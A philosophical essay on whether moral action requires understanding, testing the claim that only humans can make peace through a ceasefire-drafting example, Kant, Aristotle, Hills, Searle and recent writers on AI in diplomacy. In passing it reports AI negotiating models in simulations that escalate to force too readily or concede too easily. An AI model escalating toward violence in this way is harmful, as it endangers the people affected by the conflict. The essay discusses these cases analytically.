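# Whether moral action requires understanding: the claim that only humans can make peace, and what it means for machine ethics

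## Acting rightly and understanding why

Machine ethics, a field shared between philosophy and computer science, studies whether machines can make moral decisions and which decisions people should let them make. Writers in the field have long disagreed about whether moral action requires understanding. Some hold that an agent acts morally only if it grasps why its act is right, and that machines cannot do this. Similarly, some claim that only humans can make peace, on the grounds that ending a war takes comprehension and conscience. Opponents answer that an agent is morally competent if it responds to moral reasons reliably enough, regardless of what, if anything, it feels. A morally competent agent judges and acts well across moral situations, including unfamiliar ones. Most of the ideas on both sides are older than computers and come from Aristotle and Kant. Others come from recent philosophy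 about what a person lacks when she takes her moral opinions from somebody else.

Suppose negotiators receive three identically worded drafts of a ceasefire proposal. Under each, firing stops at six on Friday morning, both armies pull back five kilometres from the river, and the wounded prisoners go home first. A mediator with twenty years' experience wrote one because she knows what another winter of shelling would do to the towns along the river. A politician who wants a peace prize and does not care about the towns wrote another. A language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text, generated the third at an aide's request. The outcome is the same whichever draft the parties sign. Most people will still feel that the mediator did something the other two did not, but it is hard to say what.

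### Duty, chance and prompting

Kant gave a well-known example similar to the politician's in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A merchant charges everyone the same fixed price, even a child. His customers get honest service, but he keeps his prices fair because it is to his own advantage, so he acts in accordance with duty but not from duty. For Kant, the moral worth of an act, meaning the credit the agent earns by it, depends on the principle behind the act and never on its effects, so the merchant's honesty has no moral worth. Commentators such as Velleman usually add a second shopkeeper, who would prefer to shortchange his customers and refrains solely because it is forbidden, and whose honesty therefore does have moral worth.

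For Kant, helping others has moral worth when it is done from duty, not from warm feeling. A person who helps others because he enjoys their happiness deserves praise and encouragement, but his helpfulness has no true moral worth. A man who is indifferent to suffering by temperament, but helps because he ought to, shows a higher character. On this view, the mediator's pity does not in itself give her actions moral worth. Kant also insists that the moral law binds all rational beings, not only humans, so if a machine failed his test, it would be because it lacked a rational will, not because it wasn't human.

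The language model is closer to an example in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* (Book II, chapter 4). Someone can produce a grammatical sentence by chance or at another person's prompting, but he is a grammarian only if the sentence comes from his own knowledge of grammar. Similarly, Aristotle argues, a person who does just acts is just only if he acts with knowledge, chooses the act for its own sake, and acts from a firm and unchangeable character. Aristotle adds that the comparison is limited, because knowledge alone is enough for an art but has little or no importance for the virtues, where choice and character count for everything.

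A language model fits neither of the cases Aristotle excludes. Its grammar is too regular to be chance, and the aide who typed the request did not dictate the sentences. The patterns the model acquired in training may amount to its own knowledge of grammar. Even if they do, and even if something similar holds for its knowledge of ethics, the model would still have to meet the conditions about choice and character.

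### Knowing that an act is wrong and understanding why

Modern philosophers discuss doing right at another person's prompting in the literature on moral testimony. In a stock example, which Sliwa discusses in a defence of the practice, a woman named Eleanor has always enjoyed meat but comes to see that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a friend whose judgement she has every reason to trust, and the friend tells her that eating meat is wrong. If the friend is right, Eleanor now knows that eating meat is wrong in the same way she knows most of her chemistry, by being told. But if someone asks her why it is wrong, she can only mention her friend, and if she begins to wonder about leather or eggs, she will have to ask again.

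The philosopher Alison Hills gave the most fully worked-out description of what Eleanor lacks in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), and Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, restated it. Moral understanding, on this account, is understanding why some moral claim *p* is true. Let *p* be "it is wrong to release the wounded prisoners last", and let *q* be the reason, "some of them will die waiting". A person who understands why *p* judges that *p* is so and that *q* is the reason for it. In suitable circumstances she can also do the following:

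1. follow another person's explanation of why *p*;
2. explain why *p* in her own words;
3. draw the conclusion *p* from the information *q*;
4. draw a similar conclusion *p′* from similar information *q′*;
5. give the right reason *q* when she starts from *p*;
6. give the right reason *q′* when she starts from *p′*.

The items about similar cases do the most to distinguish understanding from memorization. Eleanor could memorize her friend's explanation and recite it on request, which would look much like giving the right reason, but her memory would not help her with a new case. Someone who sees why the wounded should go first will also see, without being told, that insulin for a besieged town should not wait until the end of the talks.

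Hills adds that one can understand why *p* only if *p* is true, and that understanding resembles a skill, because people usually acquire it by practice and cannot simply pass it on by telling. She values it because it enables a person to judge correctly in other circumstances and to act for the reasons that make the act right. She describes another shopkeeper, who gives the right change only because someone told him that it is right. Hills holds that his act is right but lacks moral worth, even if his motives are good, because he did not choose it for the reasons that make it right.

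Not everyone accepts this. Julia Markovits, whose objection Hills reports, compares moral advice with medical advice. If a doctor with good evidence tells me to take a drug, her advice gives me a good reason to take it, and Markovits sees no reason why sound moral advice should not do the same. Hills answers that Markovits then has trouble distinguishing the expert, who responds to the facts of the case, from the person who responds only to the expert. In her later paper, *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa argues that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list is too narrow because it leaves no room for what people learn from first-hand experience. Kenneth Boyd, in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, argues that understanding can pass from one person to another when speaker and hearer cooperate.

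Hills's account is still the most useful one for a dispute about machines because it consists largely of testable abilities. It leaves open whether a machine "judges" anything.

### What "understanding" can mean

A critic who says that a language model does not understand war may mean any of four things. The first is that the model does not grasp what words mean, so that "ceasefire" is to it only a shape that tends to appear near other shapes. The second is that it does not grasp moral reasons. A person can grasp meaning without grasping these reasons. As Hills notes, I can understand what someone means by "that remark was unkind" without knowing why the remark was unkind. Hills's list describes the grasp of moral reasons, and the term "moral understanding" is best kept for it. The third is that the model lacks felt experience, having never been cold, frightened or bereaved. The fourth is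 that it has no concern for anyone, as when a wife tells her husband that he doesn't understand and means that he doesn't care.

A person can grasp moral reasons without being concerned for others, or be concerned without grasping the reasons well. *The Object of Moral Understanding* (Dishaw, 2024) describes a selfish nutritionist who can explain his partner's illness but does not treat it as a reason to help. Hills takes the opposite example, Peter, from the philosopher Karen Jones. Peter is sincerely committed to opposing sexism and can spot gross instances, but he is bad at recognising new and subtler ones, and Jones thinks he should take the word of the women who see them. Evidence about one kind of understanding is therefore weak evidence about another. A clear explanation of why the prisoners should go first is relevant to whether the person giving it grasps moral reasons, but it is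 very weak evidence about whether he cares what happens to the prisoners.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, uses the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between two kinds of consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious, or felt, if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is something it is like to burn one's hand. A state is access conscious if its content is available to the rest of the system for use in reasoning and memory. Philosophers illustrate the difference with an imaginary creature, the zombie, which works exactly as a human being does but feels nothing. When it touches a hot stove, it screams and pulls its hand away but feels no pain. Semler takes it as obvious that a moral agent, an entity that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does, must have access consciousness. The dispute is over whether it must also have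 phenomenal consciousness. A program that stores a casualty report and changes its next draft accordingly has something at least close to access consciousness, but nobody could tell from the draft whether the program felt anything.

### Kinds of peace and kinds of machine

"Peace" is ambiguous too. Peace researchers distinguish negative peace, the absence of war and open violence, from positive peace, which Wang, Li and Liu (2026), in *Toward a humanized technology*, describe as a state of cooperation, justice and full human development. The Cold War superpowers had a negative peace that rested on the threat of mutual destruction. The paper draws on the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, who thought only positive peace could last, because a quiet but unjust society will sooner or later produce new conflict. But Fromm also thought nuclear weapons left no time to wait for positive peace, so negative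 peace had to come first.

All three ceasefire drafts aim at negative peace. Positive peace includes trust between the former enemies, which no outsider can supply for them, so neither the experienced mediator nor the language model can make positive peace alone. Anyone who claims that only humans can make peace therefore has to say which kind of peace they mean, and whether "make" includes the work of a go-between or only what the parties do themselves.

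The philosopher James Moor proposed the usual classification of machines as ethical agents in 2006. His broadest class, ethical-impact agents, includes any machine whose operation has moral consequences, such as the robot jockeys that replaced enslaved boys in camel races in Qatar. Implicit ethical agents are machines whose designers have built good conduct into them, such as a cash dispenser that pays out the correct sum. The dispenser resembles a shopkeeper who deals fairly out of self-interest, except that it has no self-interest. An explicit ethical agent represents moral considerations and reasons from them to a verdict. A full ethical agent can also justify the verdict, and it has the consciousness, intentionality and free will that we ordinarily ascribe to adult human beings.

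The language model that drafted the ceasefire has an ethical impact, and its developers presumably trained it to avoid some kinds of harm. When it lists the considerations for and against a clause and then makes a choice, it at least looks like an explicit ethical agent. Hardly anyone disputes that a machine can belong to Moor's lower classes. People disagree about whether a machine can belong to the top class, and whether it matters morally if one does.

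### What might depend on understanding

Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, reviewed the debate over machines as moral agents and found two camps. The "standard" camp requires rationality, free will or autonomy, and phenomenal consciousness. The "functionalist" camp requires only certain behaviour and reactions, which the standard camp regards as mere signs of the real thing. (Behavioural would be a better name for this second view, since a functional account in the stricter sense looks at the causal roles of an agent's inner states as well as at what the agent does.) Behdadi and Munthe concluded that the key concepts were so confused that it was unclear whether the opponents were even addressing the same question. In the case of understanding there are at least four questions that people run together:

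- Rightness: must an agent understand why an act is right for the act to be right?
- Credit: must the agent understand this to deserve praise for the act?
- Reliability: must the agent understand this to go on acting rightly when circumstances change?
- Answerability: must the agent understand this before others can fairly call it to account?

Rightness seems to require the least understanding. The merchant charges the right price, and if the mediator's draft is a good proposal, so are the other two. Kant himself grants that other causes could bring about an act's good effects without the will of a rational being. There may be exceptions. An apology from someone who regrets nothing is arguably a failed apology, and if making peace includes such acts, what the agent understands and feels could affect whether he has performed them at all.

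Kant, Aristotle and Hills set their strongest demands for giving an agent credit for acting rightly. Of the ways a machine could fail, failing to meet these demands might matter least to people under bombardment. Whether an agent deserves credit for one act doesn't settle how well it will act next time, because someone who does the right thing for the right reason one day may lose his nerve the next.

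Kant also makes a claim about reliability that goes beyond his theory of moral worth. He calls conformity to the moral law without the moral motive "contingent and precarious", because other motives will produce right acts now and then but wrong ones more often. His merchant deals fairly where there is much trade, but nothing in his reasons would keep him honest with a traveller who will never return. The politician has no reason to answer the telephone about a disputed checkpoint once he has his prize. Kant's claim is partly a prediction about behaviour, so evidence can count for or against it. Hills makes the milder claim that understanding helps a person judge correctly in new cases. Both claims could be true of human beings even if machines can become reliable in some other way. Understanding alone also does not secure good conduct in human beings, as the example of the nutritionist illustrates.

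Answerability is different again, because it seems to depend on whether someone could have understood the reason, even if he didn't at the time. A driver who speeds past a school without thinking of the children does not grasp the reason to slow down at that moment, but we blame him because he could have. Semler draws a related distinction between the capacity for moral agency and its exercise on a given occasion. The capacity may not be enough for answerability. A bright six-year-old can explain quite well why it is wrong to hit her brother, but no court would try her for it. In the ceasefire case, suppose the five-kilometre line turns out to run through a refugee camp. A mediator who drew that line will have to explain herself. If the model drew it, the obvious people to ask are the aide who typed the request and the delegation that signed without looking at a map.

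## The argument that machines cannot make peace

Most people who say that machines cannot make peace are diplomats, peacebuilders or columnists, and they usually say it while explaining what they would gladly let machines do. The claim has no standard text, and they seldom explain how they get from "a machine does not grasp what a war means" to "only people can end one". The missing steps matter because some would rule out any machine, others would rule out only today's language models, and a few would also rule out human mediators.

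### What its holders say

Sanjana Hattotuwa (2025), in *Lived experience over liked algorithms*, comes closest to stating outright that only humans can make peace. Hattotuwa advises the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, and in 2002 he was chief architect of the software that supported peace negotiations in Sri Lanka. He sees peace as "an irreducibly human achievement" that comes out of the slow and culturally specific work of changing relationships, whereas some people, he says, see conflict as a technical problem that awaits a good enough algorithm. *AI Risks for Sustainable Peace*, from the Catalan peace institute ICIP, takes a similar view. It describes peace as a pattern of interaction that lies in the links between people, groups and institutions rather than in a treaty.

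Neil Jordan's *War and Peace*, an essay for the Centre for Enterprise, Markets and Ethics, comes closer to an argument. He starts from a simulator that a Washington think tank has been developing with the White House. It generates possible agreements to end the war in Ukraine and scores how likely each party is to accept them. In trials of negotiating models, some resorted to force too readily and others gave way too easily. Jordan says a model cannot really be hostile or cautious, because it has no conscious grasp of a conflict. In his view, calling it "escalatory" means only that we, with our aims, would have tried harder to avoid force. Developers can retrain it to respond more as humans do, but humans disagree about the terms of peace, so there is no single human response to copy.

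Jordan then argues that no settlement is neutral. Every settlement requires weighing national interest against human life, environmental damage and much else, and someone has to judge how much each matters. Judging well takes prudence, wisdom, justice and moderation, which he calls "uniquely human" and which people cultivate over time. He concludes that only people can decide, though he welcomes machines that help them.

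The part of the argument about negotiation comes from Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan. His *Statement by Minister for Foreign Affairs* (2025) told the UN Security Council that for eighty years diplomacy and deterrence have depended on the assumption that the other side is a human intelligence "with a brain and a heart". In his *Speech at AI Engineer Singapore* (2026), he told software builders that people in authority can delegate work but not accountability.

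### The argument in ten steps

These remarks fit together into one argument, reconstructed below. None of these writers states all of it, and each might want to drop a step or two.

Comprehending what is at stake:

1. Whoever makes peace must comprehend what the conflict means to the people in it.
2. Comprehending this takes lived experience, which no body of data fully captures.
3. Machines have no lived experience.

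Negotiating:

4. Making peace means exchanging commitments, and a commitment is worthless unless the other side can trust whoever makes it.
5. That trust rests on the assumption that the other side has human inhibitions and something to lose, and it grows through personal dealings.
6. Nobody can assume this of a machine or have such dealings with one.

Acting morally:

7. No settlement is neutral, so whoever makes peace must judge how much each good is worth.
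8. Judging this well takes virtues that form over a human life, whereas a machine can only apply the preferences of the people who trained it.
9. Making peace also means forgiving, conceding and answering for the result, and machines can do none of these.

Conclusion:

10. Machines cannot make peace.

If making peace requires comprehension, negotiation and moral action, a machine that lacks any one of them cannot make peace. The argument's defender therefore needs only one of the three groups of premises to be true. But the argument also assumes that a single agent must do all three, and in real peace talks people divide the work. For example, the mediator who understands the river towns does not forgive anybody, and a widow who forgives may not know how to draft a clause on artillery.

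### Comprehending what is at stake

Hattotuwa grants that a machine can process billions of data points about ethnic tension and find patterns that precede violence. He asks whether it can understand why an insult that means nothing to outsiders carries centuries of humiliation for one community, or why some people choose death over dishonour. He leaves most of this as questions, but he does argue that much of what matters, such as oral history, is missing from the material language models learn from, and that data cannot fully capture what people have lived through.

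Present machines lack some of the relevant material, and people can partly fix this by recording the oral histories. Hattotuwa himself wants communities affected by a conflict to help design any system meant for them, which would be pointless if design made no difference. If no record could ever convey the experience of war, the objection applies to every machine that learns from records. It also applies to most mediators, who tend to come from elsewhere and learn about the war by reading and listening.

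A defender can reply that the mediator has at least buried someone. Like anyone who comforts a stranger, she draws on her own losses to understand other people's, and a machine has no losses to draw on. This is a good reply, but it depends on what her experience contributes. If it helps her notice that a clause about a cemetery will wreck the talks, a machine might notice the same thing in another way, and tests can show whether it does. If her experience matters even when it changes nothing she notices or says, the defender is relying on a general claim about consciousness that neither Hattotuwa nor Jordan argues for. Jordan just calls it obvious that a model has no conscious grasp of a conflict.

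Hattotuwa also says that any partial capture of lived experience is "a dangerous lie", because AI systems can present it so convincingly. The convincing presentation is a better objection than partiality alone, since every outsider's understanding of a war is partial. An envoy who has misread an insult often looks lost, and her hosts correct her, whereas a language model can write just as fluently when it has missed something. This is a strong reason to have local people check a model's work, but it applies to current systems, and better ones might show when they have missed something.

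Some of his examples set a standard that few people meet. He says no AI system can replicate Nelson Mandela's "moral imagination", the peace scholar John Paul Lederach's term for the capacity to see a turning point and create something that does not yet exist. That may be true, but nearly all human negotiators fall short of Mandela too, and some of them have ended wars. He also warns that a system trained on Western peace agreements might look for a document signed by official representatives and miss the importance of traditional reconciliation. In Navajo peacemaking, for example, a community gathers to repair a relationship rather than to determine guilt, and a Western diplomat could also miss the importance of that.

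### Negotiating with something that has nothing to lose

Balakrishnan's point about the brain and the heart is among the better-argued premises because he explains why the assumption matters. A human counterpart has inhibitions and an instinctive regard for life. If governments outsource strategic decisions to AI systems, he says, neither side can count on these any longer, and in the worst case nuclear deterrence suffers. A threat deters only if one can guess how the other side will take it. People guess partly by imagining themselves in the other's place, so they would probably guess badly with a machine.

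But Balakrishnan's argument here depends on predictability, and a counterpart can be predictable without having a heart. Some human leaders have had few inhibitions about killing, and their enemies still had to reach terms with them. If two governments could examine an AI system and run it through thousands of simulated crises, they might predict it better than they predict each other's presidents. No one can yet do this with the confidence a nuclear standoff would demand, so his warning is sound for now, but it does not show that every possible machine would make a worse counterpart.

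A defender could argue from penalties instead of prediction. A president who breaks a ceasefire may lose her allies or her office, but a machine has nothing to lose, so its word is worth nothing. That seems right about the machine's own word, but negotiators seldom give their own word. The ambassador who initials the agreement commits her government, which will still owe the withdrawal after she has retired. A government, like a machine, has no heart, but its promises are worth something because people will bear the consequences if it breaks them. The premise therefore shows that there must be people behind a commitment, but not that they must negotiate it themselves.

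Hattotuwa says trust comes from countless small interactions, such as a kept promise, a shared meal or a visit to another person's home. A kept promise is evidence that someone is reliable, and a machine that accurately reported ceasefire violations for a year would give people some similar evidence. But a shared meal is evidence that a former enemy is willing to sit down with you as an equal, and no outsider can provide that, whether a machine or a human mediator.

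Other writers argue that machines lack the necessary skills. Karishma Vaswani (2026), a Bloomberg columnist who took up Balakrishnan's remark about accountability, writes that the next diplomatic breakthrough will need a person who can read a room, which no AI model can do. C. Raja Mohan, in *AI is changing national security bureaucracy*, grants that AI may find compromises that human negotiators miss, but denies that it can replace empathy, trust-building and persuasion. He also says that AI assistants are getting better at understanding context but remain far from the human ability to judge a counterpart's mood. Such a gap can close, and TRANSCEND's *Artificial Intelligence and Nonviolent Conflict Resolution* predicts that AI will soon absorb every nonviolent technique and outdo expert trainers, even in psychological subtlety. The essay still puts "resolve" in inverted commas when it describes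 what a machine does. Anyone who accepts its prediction but still thinks that only humans can make peace has to base that view on something other than technique.

### Judging a settlement

Jordan's remarks about the word "escalatory" conflate the claim that the standard is ours with the claim that the quality we are judging is not really in the machine. The first can be true without the second, just as a road that is too steep for a cart is still steep. A model that orders a strike in nine out of ten simulated crises has a real tendency to escalate, and we would call a general escalatory on much the same grounds. A defender of Jordan's view can answer that the general has aims of his own. He can argue for his strikes and might even persuade us that we are too timid, while the model has only the aims its trainers gave it. The point about "escalatory" therefore adds little by itself, and the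 argument depends mainly on where the model's values come from.

People also get their values from others. A judge learned fairness from her parents and teachers, and she applies statutes that other people wrote, but people still regard the verdict as hers. If learning values from others disqualified her, it would disqualify every other judge too.

The defender's best answer is that people can reject what they have learned. A man whose family taught him to despise the people across the river may meet some of them and come to see that his family was wrong. Jordan may have something like this in mind when he says that people cultivate the virtues over time. In that case, a machine is disqualified because it cannot criticise its own training, and somebody would have to establish that for each kind of machine. In the constitution it published for its model Claude, the AI company Anthropic tells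 the model to challenge users when needed and to refuse even Anthropic's own instructions if they violate human dignity (University of Notre Dame, 2026). This case is awkward because a model that did so would not merely be carrying out its maker's wishes, yet it would be refusing because its maker told it to. However, a soldier may refuse an unlawful order because his instructors taught him to, and we don't usually think less of the refusal.

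Another possible answer is that the history itself matters, so that only years of choosing and living with the results can make an agent just. Aristotle does say that people become just by doing just acts, but Jordan gives no reason to think this is the only way. Suppose two negotiators are equally fair, in every kind of case and for the same reasons, but one of them became fair overnight. It would be odd to conclude that she lacks the virtue of justice. Jordan's most important premise is that virtues are uniquely human, and he asserts it without arguing for it.

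Jordan is right that no settlement is neutral. Someone has to decide how many homes a kilometre of buffer zone is worth, and there is no formula that both sides must accept. A machine's proposal therefore always reflects somebody's weighting of such trade-offs, and a government that presents one as objective is misleading people. But a human mediator's draft also reflects such a weighting, and the parties deal with this by amending the draft or walking out. Notre Dame also reports a standard from the researcher Jonathan Stray that does not require a neutral outcome. Under this standard, a system succeeds if people on opposing sides agree that it represented their views fairly, even though they still disagree with each other. A machine could meet this standard. Jordan could fairly reply that representing both sides well does not choose between them. His argument supports the conclusion that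 the parties must take responsibility for the final weighing, but not his much stronger claim that machines cannot possess the virtues.

Using AI may also weaken people's judgement, a worry that doesn't depend on machines lacking anything. ICIP's article argues that AI can discourage people from acting as moral agents and from making exceptions. An automated welfare check may turn away a family in acute need because the family's circumstances fit no category, and the frontline worker has little discretion to override the result. Rigid categories are a fault of particular systems, but the effect on the worker could be worse with a better system, because she would disagree with it less often and get out of practice. Vaswani has a similar concern about junior diplomats. An AI assistant can now do the drafting and summarising that they have long done, and it isn't clear how else they would develop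 the judgement they still need.

### Forgiving, conceding and answering for the result

The Salam Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Digital Tools and Forgiveness* (2026) gives AI several jobs in reconciliation, including documenting testimony and translating, but no role in deciding whether forgiveness has occurred. It also distinguishes linguistic sincerity, which is how sincere an apology sounds, from relational sincerity, which depends on trust and accountability between the people concerned. A language model can easily produce an apology that sounds sincere, but the apology's relational sincerity depends on the person who offers it and what that person does next.

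Forgiveness gives the defender the strongest case. Suppose a shell killed a woman's son. She can forgive the gunner or refuse to. A language model cannot forgive him on her behalf, however capable it is, because it lacks standing: the gunner did not do this to it. This premise holds for every possible machine, at least as long as nobody can wrong a machine. But a human mediator lacks standing for the same reason. Since the premise also excludes nearly every human being, it does little to distinguish machines from humans.

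Conceding works differently, because people often do it on behalf of others. A lawyer can give up part of a client's claim, and an ambassador can give up land she has never visited. The ambassador's concession counts because her government authorised it, and a government could in principle authorise a machine in the same way. The best reply for a defender of the claim that only humans can make peace is that the ambassador knows what she is giving away, but this repeats the objection about comprehension.

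Balakrishnan's remark about accountability is the one other writers repeat most readily, but it supports less than they suggest. He was talking about an AI assistant he had put together for his own work, not about peace. It helps him draft speeches and briefs, and he said that Claude had generated the presentation he was giving. His point was that whoever uses such a tool remains accountable for the result, which does not imply that the result will be worse. A minister is also accountable for work handed to a junior diplomat, and nobody infers from this that junior diplomats cannot negotiate.

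He also said that nobody can outsource personal understanding, which is closer to what the peace argument needs. A minister who doesn't understand an agreement can hardly explain why she signed it. But this only requires the minister to understand the agreement, and leaves open what her assistant must understand. Balakrishnan joked that he dreams of having his agent answer supplementary questions in Parliament, though he was unsure whether that would be legal. Answering questions in Parliament is one of the main ways a minister gives an account of himself, so having an agent do it would test his own rule.

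At the Security Council debate where Balakrishnan spoke in 2025, António Costa, the president of the European Council, called peace and security "human responsibilities" and said that they must remain so, according to the United Nations transcript. This sounds like the argument that machines cannot make peace, but Costa's claim is about what people ought to keep for themselves. He would not need to insist on it if machines were incapable of taking over these responsibilities. Someone could accept his claim and still think that machines would negotiate well.

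### Helper, mediator or party

"Machines cannot make peace" could mean that they cannot help with it, cannot mediate, or cannot be one of the parties. Hardly any of these writers would accept the first claim. Hattotuwa praises a forecasting system from Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo that can identify likely conflicts up to three years ahead, but adds that even the clearest warning is useless unless people in power act on it. Vaswani notes that in 2020 the United Nations used a platform called Remesh to gather the views of thousands of Libyans during their peace process. Regent's Park College, Oxford (2025), sees a role for AI in helping both mediators and conflict parties make decisions, but warns that careless use could derail the talks.

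The claim that only humans can make peace is least supported when it is applied to mediation. Conciliation Resources, a peacebuilding organisation, says that AI will not replace mediators, although it also expects digital third parties that closely mimic human interaction. A mediator doesn't forgive or give up territory of her own, so a machine's lack of standing to do these things cannot keep it from mediating. The remaining objections concern comprehension, trust and judgement. Their most fully argued premises mostly concern present machines, while the premises meant to cover all machines are mostly assertions. A defender of the claim can still say that the parties may refuse to deal with a machine. That would prevent it from mediating that war, whatever its abilities, but the same is true of a human envoy whom one side rejects.

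The argument is strongest when it denies that a machine can be a party to peace. A ceasefire is between people who have been shooting at each other, and if two machines agreed to stop, there would be no peace until the people stopped too. ICIP's picture of peace as a network does not rule machines out by itself, because the network can connect institutions as well as people. A machine is excluded because it has no dead to mourn and no claim to give up. If machines ever came to have interests that others could injure, this reason would no longer apply, and people might then be able to make peace with them.

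The harder case is a machine that acts for a party, with authority to offer and accept terms within limits. Jordan would say that the decision must remain with people, and formally it could. But human oversight may mean little in practice, as an opinion piece carried by Singapore Law Watch in August 2026 points out. An employee who oversees ten AI decisions a day may really review them, while one who oversees ten thousand clearly cannot, yet the organisation can say in both cases that a human is supervising. Peace talks involve fewer decisions, but a long agreement has hundreds of clauses and annexes, and exhausted delegates will sign a map they haven't read.

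## The case that moral action needs understanding

Diplomats and columnists who say that machines cannot make peace mostly assume that machines lack comprehension or virtue. Philosophers have argued for such claims at length, usually with weapons, medical decisions or hiring software in mind. They disagree about what machines lack. Some say that a machine does not grasp the meaning of its own words, others that it has no feelings or cannot reconsider its principles. Refuting one of these arguments may not refute the others, and they don't all support the same conclusion. Some show at most that a machine deserves no credit for a good ceasefire draft. Others would show that nobody can hold it accountable for a bad one, or that the parties shouldn't rely on its next draft.

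### Meaning

In the 1970s the computer scientist Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one story a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Did he eat it? The story doesn't mention this, but the program could answer that he did not. Some supporters claimed that such a program literally understood the story. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, called this view strong AI and attacked it with a thought experiment, now famous as the Chinese Room:

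1. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room. People outside pass him a batch of Chinese writing, which to him is just squiggles.
2. They pass in a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first batch by shape alone.
3. They pass in a third batch, with more English rules that tell him which symbols to hand back.
4. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers, and the English rules the program.
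5. The man gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

The man still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Yet he has done everything a computer does when it runs the program, so a computer that runs it doesn't understand Chinese either. The program has rules for arranging symbols, but nothing in those rules gives the symbols a meaning. Searle insists that the computer has no understanding at all, not even the poor understanding he has of German.

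Now suppose the story is a casualty report and the question is who should cross the river first. The man hands back characters which mean that the wounded should go first because some will die waiting. To a reader outside, he seems able to do everything on Hills's list of what a person with moral understanding can do, including giving the right reason in a new case. But he has no idea that anyone is wounded. He deserves no credit for the humane answer, and if the rules had produced a cruel one, it would be hard to hold him responsible for cruelty. The thought experiment doesn't test reliability, because Searle stipulates that the answers are as good as a native speaker's.

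The usual objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stacks of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some supporters of the reply say that he would now contain two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle responds that the English one connects "hamburger" with hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one has only rules for which squiggle follows which. He adds that the only reason to credit the Chinese one with understanding is that it gives the right answers, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough.

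That complaint is fair, but his critics can make a similar one. To conclude that no system inside the man understands Chinese, Searle has to assume that a person understands whatever any system inside him understands, and he doesn't argue for this. The man can't settle the question by introspection either, since he would report the same ignorance whether or not the memorized rules amounted to a second mind. The room is a good reason not to treat running a program and giving good answers as proof of understanding, but a much weaker reason to think that a system that does both understands nothing.

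Searle argues that giving the computer a body makes no difference, because the man could receive a camera's signals as more squiggles and send out squiggles that move a robot's legs. He says that even a program that copied the firing of every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain would not understand Chinese. A man could produce the same pattern by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, and neither he nor the pipes would understand the language. Searle admits that we would find it irresistible to credit a robot with a mind if it behaved just as we do, until we learned that it was following a formal program. By that standard, no test of how a negotiating model behaves could show that it means what it writes.

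Searle accepts that machines can think. He says people are machines that think, and that an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain could think too, perhaps even with a different chemistry. His argument covers any machine that is said to understand only because of the program it runs, including a larger language model. But he doesn't specify what the brain's relevant causal powers are, so an engineer who built a new kind of machine couldn't tell from his paper whether it had them.

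### Consciousness and blame

A dog acts, whereas a tree merely grows leaves, but we don't hold the dog morally accountable for what it does. Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, treats accountability as the mark of a moral agent and sets out two capacities that it requires. One is free choice. If somebody injects a man with a drug that makes him helplessly angry, he has not freely chosen what he does next. The other is knowledge of right and wrong, which takes several abilities:

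- having moral concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible";
- grasping basic principles, such as that it is wrong to harm people who have done nothing to warrant it;
- seeing which facts make a principle relevant, for instance that someone is pointing a loaded gun at a person's head;
- applying the principle correctly to plain cases, such as setting fire to somebody.

Himma thinks it reasonable to hold that all of this presupposes consciousness, though none of it mentions consciousness. His clearest reason is that praising or punishing something is rational only if it can consciously experience states such as pride and shame, no matter how sophisticated its computations are. Behdadi and Munthe list this as one of the two main arguments for requiring consciousness. The other is that assessing a moral situation competently requires feelings such as compassion.

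Himma's reason is more persuasive about blame than about knowledge. If a model draws a ceasefire line through a refugee camp, telling the model it should be ashamed seems pointless, though the mediator may well deserve to hear it. It is less clear why recognizing that a loaded gun is morally relevant should require felt experience. Semler denies that having moral concepts requires it.

Blame also has practical uses, some of which don't depend on shame. Suppose the delegation complains about the line, and the developer adjusts the model so that it never draws a line through a camp again. If the purpose of blame is to prevent the next wrong, the complaint has served its purpose without causing any shame. But this looks more like repair than holding someone to account. When a mechanic fixes the brakes on a car that ran someone over, nobody says the car has been held accountable for the death.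 People whose relatives died in the camp would probably want a person, not the model, to admit that drawing the line there was wrong.

This argument is about answerability and excludes only machines that aren't conscious. As Behdadi and Munthe note, Himma allows that a machine could be conscious if it were sophisticated enough and similar enough to a human.

### Rules and right reasons

*Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) is about weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. Many people find such weapons repugnant, but the three philosophers thought the arguments against them often lacked substance, and they offered two better ones.

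One argument is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules. Purves and colleagues reject a common picture of ethics, described by the philosopher Robert Louden, in which a computational procedure gives the one right answer to a moral problem. If they are right, no programmer can write instructions that give the right verdict in every situation, and a weapon that only follows instructions will sooner or later shoot someone it shouldn't. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, gives an everyday example. A programmer who wants a robot not to make people suffer might tell it not to make them cry, but the robot will then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer can add an exception for vaccines, but other cases will need exceptions too, because the robot is following a proxy for morality.

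This argument about reliability works well against a machine that follows written moral rules. But a language model judging a ceasefire relies on patterns from its training, most of which its makers couldn't state. The program it runs consists of arithmetic rather than moral rules, so a computer might still reach a judgement that nobody can put into such rules. Purves and colleagues could answer that the patterns, like rules, are stand-ins for good judgement, and may match it in familiar cases but fail in strange ones. That is a reasonable worry about present models, though only testing can show how often they fail.

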